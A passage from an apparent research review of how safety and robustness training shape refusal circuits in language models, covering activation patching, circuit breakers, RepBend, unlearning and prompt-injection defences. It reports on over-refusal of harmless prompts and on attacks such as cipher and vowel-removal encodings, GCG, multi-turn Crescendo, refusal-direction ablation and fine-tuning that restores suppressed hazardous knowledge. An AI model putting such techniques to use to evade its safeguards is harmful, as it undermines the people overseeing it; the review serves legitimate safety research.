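| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning SFT | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

ORPO models had lower attack success rates (ASRs) than SFT models and refused fewer safe prompts, so blanket refusal can't explain their advantage over SFT. But all three ORPO models refused far more safe prompts than the base models did. The attack prompts were fixed in advance, so the low ASRs may not hold against adaptive attacks.

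To find the circuits, Nguyen and colleagues replaced activations from a harmful prompt with activations from a harmless one and computed

effect = (M_patched − M_harmful) / (M_harmless − M_harmful)

Here M compares the most probable refusal and compliance tokens. An effect of 1 means the patch makes the model respond as it does to the harmless prompt. Components with positive effects therefore promote refusal, and those with negative effects suppress it. They first patched whole layers and chose the five with the largest effects. Within those layers, they patched every MLP block but only the five heads that attribution patching ranked highest.

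| Model | SFT | Reasoning SFT | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Layer 30, head 25: −0.33 | Layer 31 MLP: +0.90; layer 30, head 25: −0.20 | Spread over several MLP blocks; layer 30, head 25: −0.15 |
| Gemma-2-9B | All tested components: +0.24 to +0.47 | Layer 39 MLP: −0.44; layer 37 MLP: +0.25; heads: −0.09 to +0.08 | All tested components: +0.24 to +0.47 |
| Qwen3-8B | Late MLP blocks promote refusal | Layer 31 MLP: −0.36 | Layer 32 MLP: +0.48; strongest head: +0.19 |

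In Llama, control of refusal appears to move from attention heads under SFT to MLP blocks under the other two methods. But the dominant head under SFT works against refusal, and it does the same more weakly in the other two models, so that part of the change is a difference in strength. No one patched the components of the base models, so the study can't show which ones training recruited. It also tested only nodes, not the connections between them, so it can't detect rewiring.

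The search also favoured MLP blocks. It tested each block exactly and counted it as a single component, whereas each attention head is one of 16 or 32 in its layer and first had to pass an approximate screen. The choice of layers was also biased, towards later ones. Replacing the whole residual stream after the last layer reproduces the harmless prompt's output, so layer effects tend to rise towards the end of the network whatever the model has learned.

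Another experiment suggests that refusal is easier to control in layers other than these late ones. Nguyen and colleagues added the refusal direction to the Gemma model with reasoning training. Adding it in the layers where it was largest relative to the activations cut the WildJailbreak ASR from 36.0% to 17.2%. Adding it at the same strength in the layers with the largest patching effects cut the ASR only from 38.0% to 32.8%.

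### What the reasoning models had in common

Reasoning SFT produced uneven circuits dominated by MLP blocks in all three models. In each model, the SFT and ORPO refusal directions were also more similar to each other than either was to the reasoning SFT direction. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that reasoning training creates a distinct refusal pathway.

A simpler explanation is that the replies start differently. Reasoning SFT uses the same loss as SFT and differs only in its training text, which often begins by analysing the request instead of apologising. If Labunets is right that the opening words of refusals shape the refusal direction, this difference alone should change the direction. The Gemma and Qwen reasoning models always wrote their analysis first, and the experimenters had to strip it out to recognise refusals. Patching may therefore have measured these models at a different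 point in the decision. This objection applies less to Llama, whose reasoning version often refused direct requests without visible analysis.

The ORPO comparison has its own confound, because all of ORPO's prompts came from BeaverTails, a safety dataset that supplied only a fifth of the prompts for the other two methods. Like the outer step of adversarial training, ORPO also favours one reply and penalises another. If a robustness-trained model had a different circuit from an SFT model, the difference in losses alone might explain it.

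The rankings were stable in only some models. When Nguyen and colleagues resampled the prompts, the rank correlation with the original order averaged 0.93 for Gemma with reasoning training but 0.45 for SFT and 0.39 for ORPO. Between two runs of one Gemma ORPO checkpoint under matched settings, the model's responses to 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance.

In Gemma's SFT and ORPO models, the components with even effects look more like a chain in which every component is needed than like the redundant set the paper describes. Replacing one of several redundant components should change little, but replacing any one of these ten had an effect of at least 0.24. The individual effects add up to at least 2.4, although replacing everything gives an effect of only 1.

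### Circuit type and attack type

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that circuit type predicts which attacks work. They argue that attention heads respond to particular words, so circuits that depend on heads should be vulnerable to attacks that reframe a request, for example as role play. Circuits that depend on MLP blocks should resist reframing but fail when the request is encoded, for example by removing its vowels.

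The Llama results fit this explanation: after SFT, role play succeeded 65% of the time, compared with about 10% to 17% for reframing attacks after reasoning SFT and almost none after ORPO. The Gemma results don't fit, because its SFT and ORPO models had the same even pattern of effects, yet reframing attacks succeeded roughly 50% to 60% of the time on the SFT model and never on the ORPO model. Patching also found no concentration of effects in the attention heads of Gemma's SFT model, so such a concentration can't explain its vulnerability.

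Qwen was already vulnerable to encoded requests before training, with an attack success rate above 70% for both encodings. It may be better at reading encoded text. After ORPO, removing the vowels still worked on 11 of 60 requests (95% interval about 11% to 30%). The link between circuit type and attack is a hypothesis, because it rests on nine trained models and the circuit types were matched to attacks after the fact. One test would be to change a circuit component and check whether only the predicted attack becomes easier.

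### Gate and amplifier heads

In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) looked for the connections between components, which single-component tests miss. The study proposes that a "gate" head in a middle layer reads a signal that the content is sensitive and starts the refusal, and that later "amplifier" heads strengthen it. It pairs each prompt about a harmful request or a topic censored in China with a similar harmless prompt.

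Let ℓ(p) be how improbable the model finds the harmless prompt's answer when it is given prompt p. This is higher for the sensitive prompt s than for its harmless control c. Frank swapped one head's activations between the two prompts and measured

necessity = [ℓ(s) − ℓ(s, head from c)] / [ℓ(s) − ℓ(c)]

sufficiency = [ℓ(c, head from s) − ℓ(c)] / [ℓ(s) − ℓ(c)]

A gate should score above zero on both. Frank then set the gate's output to zero and checked whether later heads contributed less to refusal.

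| Model | Gate | Necessity | Sufficiency | Later heads that contributed less without the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Layer 17, head 17 | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | Layer 13, head 7 | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Layer 13, head 2 | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

The effects are small but probably real. In Qwen, none of 10,000 random sign reshufflings produced a joint score as high as the gate's. In a smaller test, removing the gate lowered later contributions by 10.5% on average, while removing random heads at similar depths lowered them by 3.9%. The gate ranked 292nd of 1,152 heads by direct contribution to the output, so a search for heads that directly produce refusal words would have missed it. But Frank ran the swap on just ten candidate heads in Qwen, and an untested head might score higher.

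In each model, one later head contributed more to refusal when the gate was absent. This is consistent with the head acting as a backup, but the study did not test whether these heads compensate for the missing gate.

Removing the gate hardly changed what the models wrote. Human annotators judged 33 Phi replies to harmful requests in each condition. They counted 33 refusals from the normal model, 32 without the gate, and 30 when the intervention covered five heads in the gate's layer. Refusals fell to 8 when it covered ten heads across several layers. None of the six conditions removed ten random heads, so general damage to the model may explain some of that drop. In Gemma, automated scoring found 29 refusals out of 30 even after the widest intervention.

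Frank also tested requests written in a substitution cipher taught in the prompt. The signal of sensitive content fell by 66% in Qwen, 88% in Phi and 70% in Gemma. The gate's necessity, measured on that signal, fell by 70% in Qwen and about 99% in the other two. The models mostly treated the requests as puzzles to decode. In Phi, the signal rose above its harmless level only in layers 24 to 29, well after the gate in layer 13. The model may have recognised the content too late for the gate to use it, or the late signal may just come from decoding the cipher.

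When Frank copied the gate's activation from the plain request into Phi's run on the enciphered version, refusals rose from 0 to 58 out of 120. No human checked this automated count. The gate therefore seems able to start a refusal in Phi, but plain requests can trigger one without it. The same test on Qwen produced no refusals, but Qwen refused only 9 of the 120 plain prompts, so the test had little chance of succeeding.

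Robustness training could add a later gate that reads the delayed signal, which would be a new circuit, or it could strengthen the amplifiers. Stronger amplifiers would do little against the cipher if the original gate never activated them. These are predictions, because Frank did not compare models before and after robustness training.

### Spreading refusal over more heads

One method is designed to change the set of heads directly. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) ranked heads by how much of their output lay along the refusal direction. Masking the top 50 of Llama-3-8B's 1,024 heads made it answer harmful requests that it had refused before. Jailbreak prompts lowered the combined score of the top eight heads in Llama-2.

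One training method randomly switches off attention heads and scales up the rest, so the model can't rely on any small group. After this training, masking the highest-ranked heads did less damage to refusal, and several jailbreaks became less effective. This is the most direct evidence that training can bring more heads into refusal, but the masking test closely resembles the training. A low harm score after masking can also reflect confusion rather than refusal. With 200 heads masked, an ordinary Qwen model answered 46% of harmful requests by saying that it did not understand.

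A model might not need new attention heads to resist attacks. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) distinguishes heads that attacks suppress from heads that stay active. Training could give the active heads more influence over refusal by changing only the connections after them.

### What adversarial training has to change

He and colleagues studied how little of a model latent adversarial training needs to alter. They worked with text classifiers, mainly one that labels film reviews as positive or negative, so their results concern resistance to attack in general and not refusal. They froze every head and MLP block and trained only a correction to the stream at one layer:

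h' = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

R defines 64 directions, and training learns W and b, which set new values along those directions and leave the rest of h unchanged. In Llama-3.1-8B, this method trained a number of parameters equal to 0.0066% of the model's parameter count and lowered the success rate of greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) attacks from 97% to 15%. Full latent adversarial training lowered it to 2%.

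Most of the resistance therefore did not require changing the weights of any existing component. The correction is itself an added component, and it changes the inputs to later heads and blocks, so the circuit may still have changed. But much of a robustness-trained model's resistance can come from a small change in the inputs to its original components.

In Pythia-1.4B, GCG succeeded 61% of the time when the correction covered only the last token and 26% when it covered the last 20. He et al. prove for a simplified case that correcting one token leaves the disturbance at neighbouring tokens, and that later attention heads can carry it back. Researchers who patch only the last token of a chat prompt could therefore miss a change that spans several tokens. Corrections in late layers also worked much worse than those in early or middle layers, probably because the disturbance had already spread.

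To save computation, He and colleagues generated the training attacks on a copy of the model with some MLP neurons removed. They scored each neuron by summing |activation × gradient| over examples, which is the size of the attribution-patching estimate of the effect of setting the neuron to zero. The table shows how often GCG then succeeded against the full Pythia model.

| Neurons removed from the copy | GCG success rate |
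|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| 25%, lowest activation × gradient | 33% |
| 25%, smallest difference in activation | 97% |
| 25%, random | 95% |
| 50%, lowest activation × gradient | 89% |

Differences in activation identified the neurons that matter for an attack no better than chance. These neurons were mostly in early and middle layers. However, they are the neurons needed to build useful training attacks, and adversarial training does not necessarily change the same ones. The effect of removing neurons also depends on the task. On a spam-detection task, removing 25% of them lowered the GCG success rate from 26% to 8%.

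## Disrupting harmful output instead of recognising harmful requests

Circuit breakers are meant to act when a model has failed to refuse and is already producing harmful text. Zou and colleagues argue that the method should work against any attack, because the activations behind a harmful reply do not depend on the prompt that led to it. Later studies have tested that assumption, and also whether the training removes harmful knowledge or only makes it hard to use.

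### What the loss leaves open

Let h be the original model's activation on a piece of harmful text and h′ the trained model's activation on the same text. The rerouting loss is

L_reroute = max(0, cos(h, h′))

Zou and colleagues applied it at layers 10 and 20.

Cosine similarity ignores length. If h = (3, 4), then h′ = (−4, 3) and h′ = (−40, 30) both bring the loss to zero, so the training does not limit how large activations on harmful text become. Making them larger may even be the easiest way to reduce the loss. Adding a vector of length 50 at right angles to h, which has length 5, lowers the cosine similarity to about 0.1 without cancelling any part of h. Attention heads and MLP blocks rescale their input to a standard size, so they would then receive the original content about ten times weaker. If real models work this way, the training weakens the original activation's relative contribution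 without erasing it. Zou and colleagues report that activations grow in this way but do not explain why.

### What the 2024 analysis found

Zou and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B the opening of a harmful answer, as if the model had already written it, and compared each trained model's activations with those of the original model at each token. In Llama, the activations at layer 5 hardly changed. From layer 10, their cosine similarity to the original activations fell sharply and their norm (length) rose steeply, before the model had generated any text. With another harmful opening, the norm rose at layer 20 but not much at layer 10.

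In one Mistral example with a key word's spelling disguised, the disruption came later. The cosine similarity fell only slightly, and the norms in later layers jumped after generation began. Zou and colleagues say that models under attack commonly start a harmful answer, then switch to meaningless text before revealing anything useful.

The drop in cosine similarity from layer 10 mainly confirms that the training did what the loss rewards. The growth in norm and the delayed disruption are more informative, because the loss rewards neither. But the published curves cover three harmful openings and no harmless ones, so they don't show how specific the effect is to harm. The model also reads the supplied opening, so the early cases don't show whether the disruption comes from recognising harmful text or from producing it.

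### Stopping the output with a probe

Zou and colleagues also tried monitoring the model without changing it. They trained probes on the original model's activations at each token of harmful and ordinary replies. If a probe flagged any token during generation, the system stopped and returned a refusal. They set the threshold so that the probes and the circuit breakers refused about equally often on 500 harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The attack success rate (ASR) is the average over plain requests and four attacks.

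| Defence | Mistral ASR | Mistral WildChat refusals | Llama ASR | Llama WildChat refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.6% | 2.0% | 32.6% | 2.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.0% | 3.6% | 9.0% | 6.2% |
| Small neural-network probe | 14.3% | 3.6% | 6.8% | 6.2% |
| Circuit breakers | 11.2% | 3.4% | 3.1% | 6.2% |

The neural-network probe achieved about 96% of the circuit breakers' reduction in attack success rate for Mistral and 87% for Llama. The original models' activations during writing therefore already carried enough information to stop most of these replies, so circuit-breaker training did not have to teach the models to recognise harm. It may only have made them disrupt their output in response to a signal that was already there, which would fit the signs of harm that Chua and colleagues found in replies to jailbreaks.

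The comparison favours the probes in one respect, because the attackers did not know about them or optimise against them, as Zou and colleagues acknowledge. Like other probes, they may also have detected subject matter instead of harm.

### A barrier behind refusal

If circuit breakers act separately from refusal, they should still help after an attacker has disabled refusal. Zou and colleagues tested an attack that shifts activations along directions related to refusal. It succeeded on 91.2% of harmful requests to the original Llama-3-8B and on 8.7% of those to the version with circuit breakers.

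Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025) later got a less favourable result in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, when they edited the refusal direction out of the weights, as Arditi and colleagues had done. After the edit, the original model fulfilled 80.3% of harmful requests and the circuit-breaker model fulfilled 33.8%, up from 13.4% before. So the circuit breakers provided some protection without the refusal direction, but part of the model's resistance still depended on it.

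### The same words after a different conversation

*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* criticises circuit breakers for treating refusal as the main safety-relevant representation, without separating it from the model's encoding of harmfulness. The criticism applies better to the refusal direction, because circuit breakers' rerouting loss contains no refusal term. The loss contains no measure of harmfulness either, and acts on whatever distinguishes the harmful training texts from the ordinary ones.

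The range of harms covered in training therefore matters. Zou and colleagues trained a separate model on each of six categories of harm, and each model resisted attacks best in its own category. Training on broad categories such as illegal activities carried over to other categories better than training on narrow ones such as cybercrime.

Conversations test the assumption about prompts more directly. Bullwinkel and colleagues took five harmful replies they had obtained from the circuit-breaker Llama through gradual conversations. They fed each reply back to the model, either after the full conversation or after a direct request for the same thing. The activations at layer 20 mostly overlapped with those for harmless text when the reply followed the conversation, but moved towards those for harmful text when the same words followed the direct request.

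Presenting the whole conversation as one user message made almost no difference, so it did not matter whether the model appeared to have written the earlier replies. In some cases, preventing the model from attending to those replies made a probe rate the final reply as more harmful. The probe may not measure harmfulness itself, but the activations behind a harmful reply clearly depend on what precedes it. Consistent with this, automated attack conversations succeeded against the original model 64.2% of the time, only 10 percentage points more often than against the circuit-breaker model.

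Zou and colleagues limited their claims to single-turn conversations, and the weakness to multi-turn attacks seems to come largely from the training data. In *X-Boundary*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) added harmful conversations to circuit-breaker training. The success rate of Crescendo, the attack that Bullwinkel and colleagues studied, then fell from 34% to 10% on Llama-3-8B.

### Harmless text that looks harmful

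This wider training also made models refuse more harmless prompts. Lu and colleagues measured this with test sets including XSTest, OR-Bench and PHTest. ActorAttack is another attack spread over several turns.

| Training of Llama-3-8B | ASR, ActorAttack | ASR, Crescendo | XSTest refusals | OR-Bench refusals | PHTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 34.0% | 6.8% | 8.0% | 13.7% |
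| Refusals only (SFT) | 19.5% | 8.0% | 27.2% | 22.0% | 57.3% |
| Circuit breakers | 16.5% | 10.0% | 23.6% | 36.0% | 52.0% |
| X-Boundary | 16.5% | 10.0% | 8.4% | 8.0% | 28.7% |

Lu and colleagues attribute the refusals of harmless requests to activations that are close to those for harmful ones. In their account, a question about a drug's health effects produces activations similar to those for a request to make the drug, so training that disrupts one also disrupts the other. Their evidence is a set of two-dimensional plots in which some harmless examples are mixed in with harmful ones. But ordinary refusal training raised over-refusal about as much, so the problem is not specific to disrupting activations.

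X-Boundary adds a loss that separates the two groups:

L_separate = max(0, cos(h′_refusal, h_borderline))

Here h′_refusal is the trained model's activation on a refusal of a harmful request, and h_borderline is the original model's activation on a harmless exchange that resembles a harmful one. The loss uses refusals because the rest of the training tends to move activations on harmful text towards those on refusals. Over-refusal fell on all three tests in the table, and resistance to the two attacks did not fall. X-Boundary also trains the model to preserve its activations on borderline exchanges, so the separation loss may not account for all of the drop in over-refusal.

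Yousefpour and colleagues found similar damage in the circuit-breaker Llama that Zou and colleagues released. The share of harmless prompts written in the style of attacks that the model answered fell from 92.0% to 52.4%. Its XSTest score, which partly reflects its training data, did not fall. When Yousefpour and colleagues trained their own circuit breakers on a different mixture of harmful and harmless text, the model still answered 89.2% of the attack-style prompts. Its average attack success rate was 8.6%, against 8.0% for the released version. The damage therefore depends heavily on which texts' representations the training preserves, and much of it can be avoided while keeping nearly the same resistance to attacks.

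### Representation bending

Yousefpour and colleagues' own method, RepBend, disrupts harmful text more openly. If v is the trained model's activation minus the original's, the loss is

L = ½‖v_safe‖ − α‖v_unsafe‖ − βS + γKL

The first term keeps activations on safe text, including refusals of harmful requests, near their original values. The second rewards distance from the original activations on harmful replies, with no upper limit, so the loss favours large changes there. S is the average cosine similarity among activations for harmful requests, whether a refusal or a harmful reply follows. Because the first term keeps the refusal activations nearly fixed, S should move the harmful-reply activations towards them. The KL term preserves the model's predictions on safe text.

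This combination seems to produce refusals much more often than garbled text. The RepBend version of Llama-3-8B produced garbled text for only 3 of 320 harmful requests, and removing S made the model much less safe. Mistral produced garbled text more often. Yousefpour and colleagues suspect that Mistral needed stronger bending because it was less safe to begin with.

The breakdown appears when an experimenter forces the model to begin a harmful answer instead of refusing. Yousefpour and colleagues examined two such cases with the logit lens, which converts the activation at each layer into a prediction of the next token. After the forced opening, the later layers of the RepBend-trained model predicted random tokens with low confidence. The original Llama continued fluently from whatever opening it received, even a refusal.

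They also compared activations for 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts and found that the average distance between the two groups was larger after RepBend, especially in later layers. Yousefpour and colleagues suggest that the original model may have been unable to distinguish the groups. This is doubtful because Zou and colleagues' probes separated harmful from ordinary replies well in an untreated Llama. Yousefpour and colleagues also did not adjust the distances for the size of the activations, which this training could easily have increased. RepBend can also achieve its low ASR through blanket refusal, as it did for Qwen in the HARC comparison.

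### Hidden or removed

If training removed a capability, an attacker would have nothing to recover. Yousefpour and colleagues report that RepBend models can relearn harmful content when fine-tuned on it, but fine-tuning could also teach them that content from scratch. A better test is to leave the weights unchanged and alter only the vectors fed into the model. Under one such attack, the RepBend Llama fulfilled 39.1% of harmful requests, compared with 58.4% for the original. Much of the ability to produce harmful answers therefore remained, although the judge also counts incompetent attempts as fulfilled requests.

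Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, tested circuit breakers on a harmless substitute task. They trained a model to answer multiple-choice questions correctly only when the prompt contained a password, using circuit breakers to disrupt its activations when the password was absent. With the password, its accuracy stayed within 4 percentage points of the original, so the knowledge was still in the model. Le and colleagues describe it as "gated, not destroyed". Removing the low-rank correction also restored the earlier model, but this is weaker evidence because it simply undoes the training.

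Resetting activations along one direction in a few layers recovered 99% of the lost accuracy before circuit-breaker training and none of it afterwards. Le and colleagues attribute the failure to the circuit breaker's correction acting again every time the model runs, so that later layers undo a fixed repair made in earlier ones. In a second circuit-breaker model, built by other researchers, the same repair restored nearly all the correct answers, but the surrounding text was often incoherent. Recovery was 35% when only coherent answers were counted. Circuit breakers can evidently make a model's writing incoherent while leaving it able to choose the right answer.

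Older work on unlearning, which tries to delete hazardous knowledge from a model, suggests the same. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), a forerunner of circuit breakers, pushes activations on hazardous text towards a random vector of large norm. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) compared RMU with ordinary safety training by DPO and with negative preference optimization (NPO), which lowers the probability of hazardous answers. They tested the models on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, where guessing scores 25% and the original model scored 64.4%.

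| Test | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal use | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Logit lens, best layer | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| One direction per layer removed | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Fine-tuning on 10 harmless examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |

Łucki and colleagues recovered the fewest answers from RMU models when they used the logit lens, but the most when they removed a direction from each layer. Fine-tuning on ten examples that did not contain the hazardous knowledge also restored it, so the knowledge must still have been in the model. Knowledge was harder to recover after NPO, but NPO did more damage to general knowledge. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) also restored performance by training on ordinary web text, usually within 100 steps, and concluded that unlearning teaches the model a filter.

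*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) argues that even methods designed to resist such fine-tuning leave the suppressed knowledge in the model's parameters. Circuit breakers may be harder to undo than RMU, since the fixed repairs in Le and colleagues' first model failed so thoroughly against them. The equivalent of Łucki and colleagues' test would be to fine-tune a circuit-breaker model on harmless text alone, then check whether coherent harmful answers return.

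## Refusing because a prompt looks like an attack

A model can also resist known attacks without getting any better at recognising or disrupting harm. Robustness training rewards the model for refusing the attack prompts in its data, whichever feature of those prompts causes the refusal. Attack prompts often share stock phrases, unusual formatting or an extra instruction near the end, so a model that refuses any prompt with one of these features will do well on the attacks it was trained on.

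### Two rules that agree on the training data

Let h be 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one, and let a be 1 when the prompt carries a particular attack artifact and 0 when it does not. R(h, a) is the share of such prompts that the model refuses. An artifact shortcut is a rule that fits the training data through a instead of h. In its pure form, the model refuses every prompt with the artifact and no others:

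R(1, 1) = R(0, 1) = 1 and R(1, 0) = R(0, 0) = 0

A model that recognises harm in any wording, and always acts on it, would instead show

R(1, 1) = R(1, 0) = 1 and R(0, 1) = R(0, 0) = 0

*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes jailbreaking as a failure of invariance, because changing a prompt's surface form moves the model away from refusal even though the intent stays the same. The shortcut of refusing because a prompt looks like an attack is also a failure of invariance, but towards refusal.

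Suppose the training data contains 100 harmful prompts, 95 of which carry the artifact, and 100 harmless prompts, 5 of which carry it. The rule "refuse if the artifact is present" correctly refuses 95 harmful prompts and correctly answers 95 harmless ones, so it scores 95%. Now suppose the artifact becomes independent of harm, with 50 prompts of each kind carrying it. The rule is then right on 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, so it scores 50%, the same as guessing at random. More generally, if a share p of each group carries the artifact, the rule is right on p of the harmful prompts and 1 − p of the harmless ones, so it scores 50% whatever p is.

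The shortcut gives the wrong answer on only 10 of the 200 training prompts, and a model could memorise those. Model E in the earlier worked example is a milder case because it adds the shortcut to an older rule that still catches plain harmful requests.

The example also shows a problem with Li and colleagues' condition for shortcuts, which requires the surface feature to carry far more information about the label than the intent does. Here the artifact carries about 0.71 bits about whether a prompt is harmful. But if the labels are correct, intent determines the label completely and carries the full 1 bit, so the condition can't hold. Whether a model learns a shortcut probably depends on how easily it can extract each kind of information. An early layer can detect a stock phrase, while judging intent may take most of the network.

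### Three tests of prompt-injection defences

Li and colleagues looked for shortcuts in versions of Llama-3 and Mistral trained with StruQ and SecAlign, two defences against prompt injection. StruQ marks instructions and outside data as separate fields and trains the model to prioritise the instructions. SecAlign adds preference training on pairs of good and bad replies. The attacks in such training data are mostly explicit attempts to override earlier instructions and usually come late in the prompt. All the test prompts were harmless, so any increase in refusals was an error.

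In the position test, they put two unrelated questions from the same benchmark into one prompt. These are the results for MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects:

| Model | Defence | First question refused | Second question refused | First question correct | Second question correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | None | 0.5% | 4.0% | 68.0% | 62.0% |
| Llama-3 | StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% | 60.0% | 5.0% |
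| Llama-3 | SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% | 55.0% | 29.5% |
| Mistral | None | 2.7% | 2.3% | 45.5% | 48.6% |
| Mistral | StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% | 29.9% | 19.1% |
| Mistral | SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% | 30.8% | 3.8% |

With StruQ, Llama-3 refused 6% of the questions placed first and 90% of those placed second. Li and colleagues counted any reply from which they could not extract an answer, not only explicit refusals. The prompt format may explain part of the result. It put the second question in a separate field labelled as input, and StruQ trains models not to follow instructions in a data field. A model that ignored a question there might be doing roughly what its developers wanted.

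That explanation doesn't work for Mistral, whose prompts put both questions in a single instruction. Refusals of the second question still rose from 2.3% to 62.2% with StruQ and to 89.6% with SecAlign. The baseline is somewhat uncertain because, in one description of the experiment, the undefended models answered one question at a time. A test with five questions per prompt removes most of this doubt, because the undefended Mistral kept answering while the StruQ version's response rate dropped sharply from the second question onwards.

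The evidence on trigger words is weaker. Li and colleagues asked each model whether a prompt was an injection attempt and counted a "yes" as a refusal. Of 113 harmless prompts, each containing three words common in attacks, the undefended Llama-3 flagged 8, the StruQ version 14 and the SecAlign version 18. The corresponding counts for Mistral were 3, 17 and 0. The increases of 40 to 50 percentage points that they highlight come from external filters, not from StruQ or SecAlign.

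Even for the filters, those increases are larger than the effect of the trigger words alone, because the prompts with and without them came from different collections. LakeraGuard flagged 9.1% of ordinary harmless prompts and 58.5% of harmless prompts with trigger words. When Li and colleagues deleted the words from the second set, the filter still flagged 47.7% of them. The words account for about 11 of the 49 points, and something else about the prompts accounts for the rest. For another filter, ProtectAIv2, deleting the words removed 30 points of a 40-point increase.

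In the third test, on unfamiliar topics, Mistral's average accuracy on three academic benchmarks fell from 23.3% to 12.1% with StruQ and to 10.1% with SecAlign. Li and colleagues attribute this to poor generalisation beyond the topics in the defence data, but they did not compare familiar topics with unfamiliar ones. The Mistral averages also match those from the position test almost exactly, so they probably include the refused second questions. The result therefore adds little to the position test.

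Position is therefore the best-supported of the three shortcuts. The evidence is behavioural, so it shows a rule that these models follow but not which layers or components compute it. It also concerns prompt injection, where an instruction's position in the prompt can legitimately affect whether the model should obey it, whereas position does not affect whether a user's request is harmful.

### Refusal triggers

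Harmful training examples also contain harmless wording, such as a polite opening or an everyday task. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) call this harmless wording a refusal trigger. They had GPT-4o remove the harmful content from each training request and keep the rest. For instance, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request to retrieve documents from one legally. They then made three more versions of each trigger, progressively less similar to the original.

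They fine-tuned a version of Llama-3 whose refusals an earlier developer had largely removed. In one run, they trained it only on refusals of harmful requests. In another, they gave refusals 20% of the weight in the loss and ordinary helpful replies 80%. The table shows how many of the harmless requests each model refused.

| Harmless request | Before training | Refusals only | Refusals at 20% weight |
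|---|---|---|---|
| Original trigger | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Reworded, same content | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| One element dropped | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Freely changed | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

The rise from 3.6% to 100% is limited evidence for triggers. The model was trained only on refusals, so it had no examples of requests it should answer, and it also refused nearly all of the freely changed requests. The last column is better evidence, because that model had learned to answer ordinary requests and refused less often as requests became less like the training examples. Rewording a request without changing its content made almost no difference, however, so the model seems to have responded more to the subject and the actions mentioned than to particular words.

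Resemblance to a trigger can't explain all the new refusals. After fine-tuning on refusals and general instructions from the Alpaca dataset, the same Llama model refused 96% of grade-school maths problems, which have little in common with harmful requests. The model may have learned to refuse by default and answer only prompts that resembled its helpful examples. Qwen2.5, trained the same way, refused 30%.

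Xue and colleagues also examined activations in a version of Llama-2 trained only on refusals. They measured how similar two prompts were by taking the cosine similarity between their last-token activations, averaged across layers from layer 15 onwards. For each harmless query in a separate test set, they found the 5 to 20 most similar triggers. The queries that the model refused were more similar to their nearest triggers than the queries it answered were to theirs.

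This is a correlation, and the decision to refuse could be causing the similarity. Researchers expect to find that decision at the last token in the later layers, and models trained this way refused about 95% of the triggers. Any two prompts that a model is about to refuse may therefore have similar activations there, whatever their wording. Researchers could avoid this problem by measuring similarity in the model before fine-tuning and checking whether it predicts refusals afterward. Removing the component that a query's activations share with those of its nearest triggers would test whether that component causes the refusal.

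### When an artifact is good evidence

Refusing more often when an artifact is present is not always a mistake, because few people with an ordinary question disguise it in lookalike characters or add a string of nonsense to the end. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this argument for refusing disguised text but take no position on it.

How strongly an artifact indicates harm depends on how common it is in harmless prompts and how common harmful prompts are. In the training data above, 95% of the prompts with the artifact were harmful. If 100 of 10,000 prompts in real use are harmful and the artifact rates stay the same, the artifact appears in 95 harmful prompts and 495 harmless ones, so only 16% of the prompts with it are harmful. If only one in 10,000 harmless prompts had it, the figure would be about 99%. Refusals based on the artifact would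 then rarely be mistaken, at least until attackers stopped using it.

A model can also weigh the artifact together with the content of the request. In the example, the artifact is 19 times as common in harmful prompts as in harmless ones, so seeing it multiplies the odds of harm by 19, provided that the artifact and the content are independent pieces of evidence. If the content alone suggests a 20% chance of harm, the odds go from 1:4 to 19:4 and the chance rises to 83%. If the content suggests a chance of 1 in 1,000, the artifact raises it only to about 2%. Using the artifact becomes a fault when the model relies on it instead of judging the request. A model that used it sensibly would refuse more borderline requests, but would still answer clearly harmless ones and refuse clearly harmful ones that lack the artifact.

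### Crossing harm with the artifact

Separating these cases requires four groups of prompts: harmful and harmless requests, each with and without the artifact. Each request should be clearly harmful or clearly harmless, because a sensible model and one using a shortcut could both refuse a borderline request with the artifact. The harmless requests should also match the harmful ones in topic, or a model could pass by reacting to the topic.

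| Rule | Harmful, with artifact | Harmful, without | Harmless, with artifact | Harmless, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack-invariant recognition | Refuses | Refuses | Answers | Answers |
| Artifact as extra evidence | Refuses | Refuses | Mostly answers | Answers |
| Pure shortcut | Refuses | Complies | Refuses | Answers |
| Blanket refusal | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

All four rules give the same result for harmful prompts with the artifact, the only group that many attack benchmarks test. The harmful prompts without the artifact should include disguised requests as well as plain ones. Otherwise a model like E would pass in that group and fail only on harmless prompts with the artifact.

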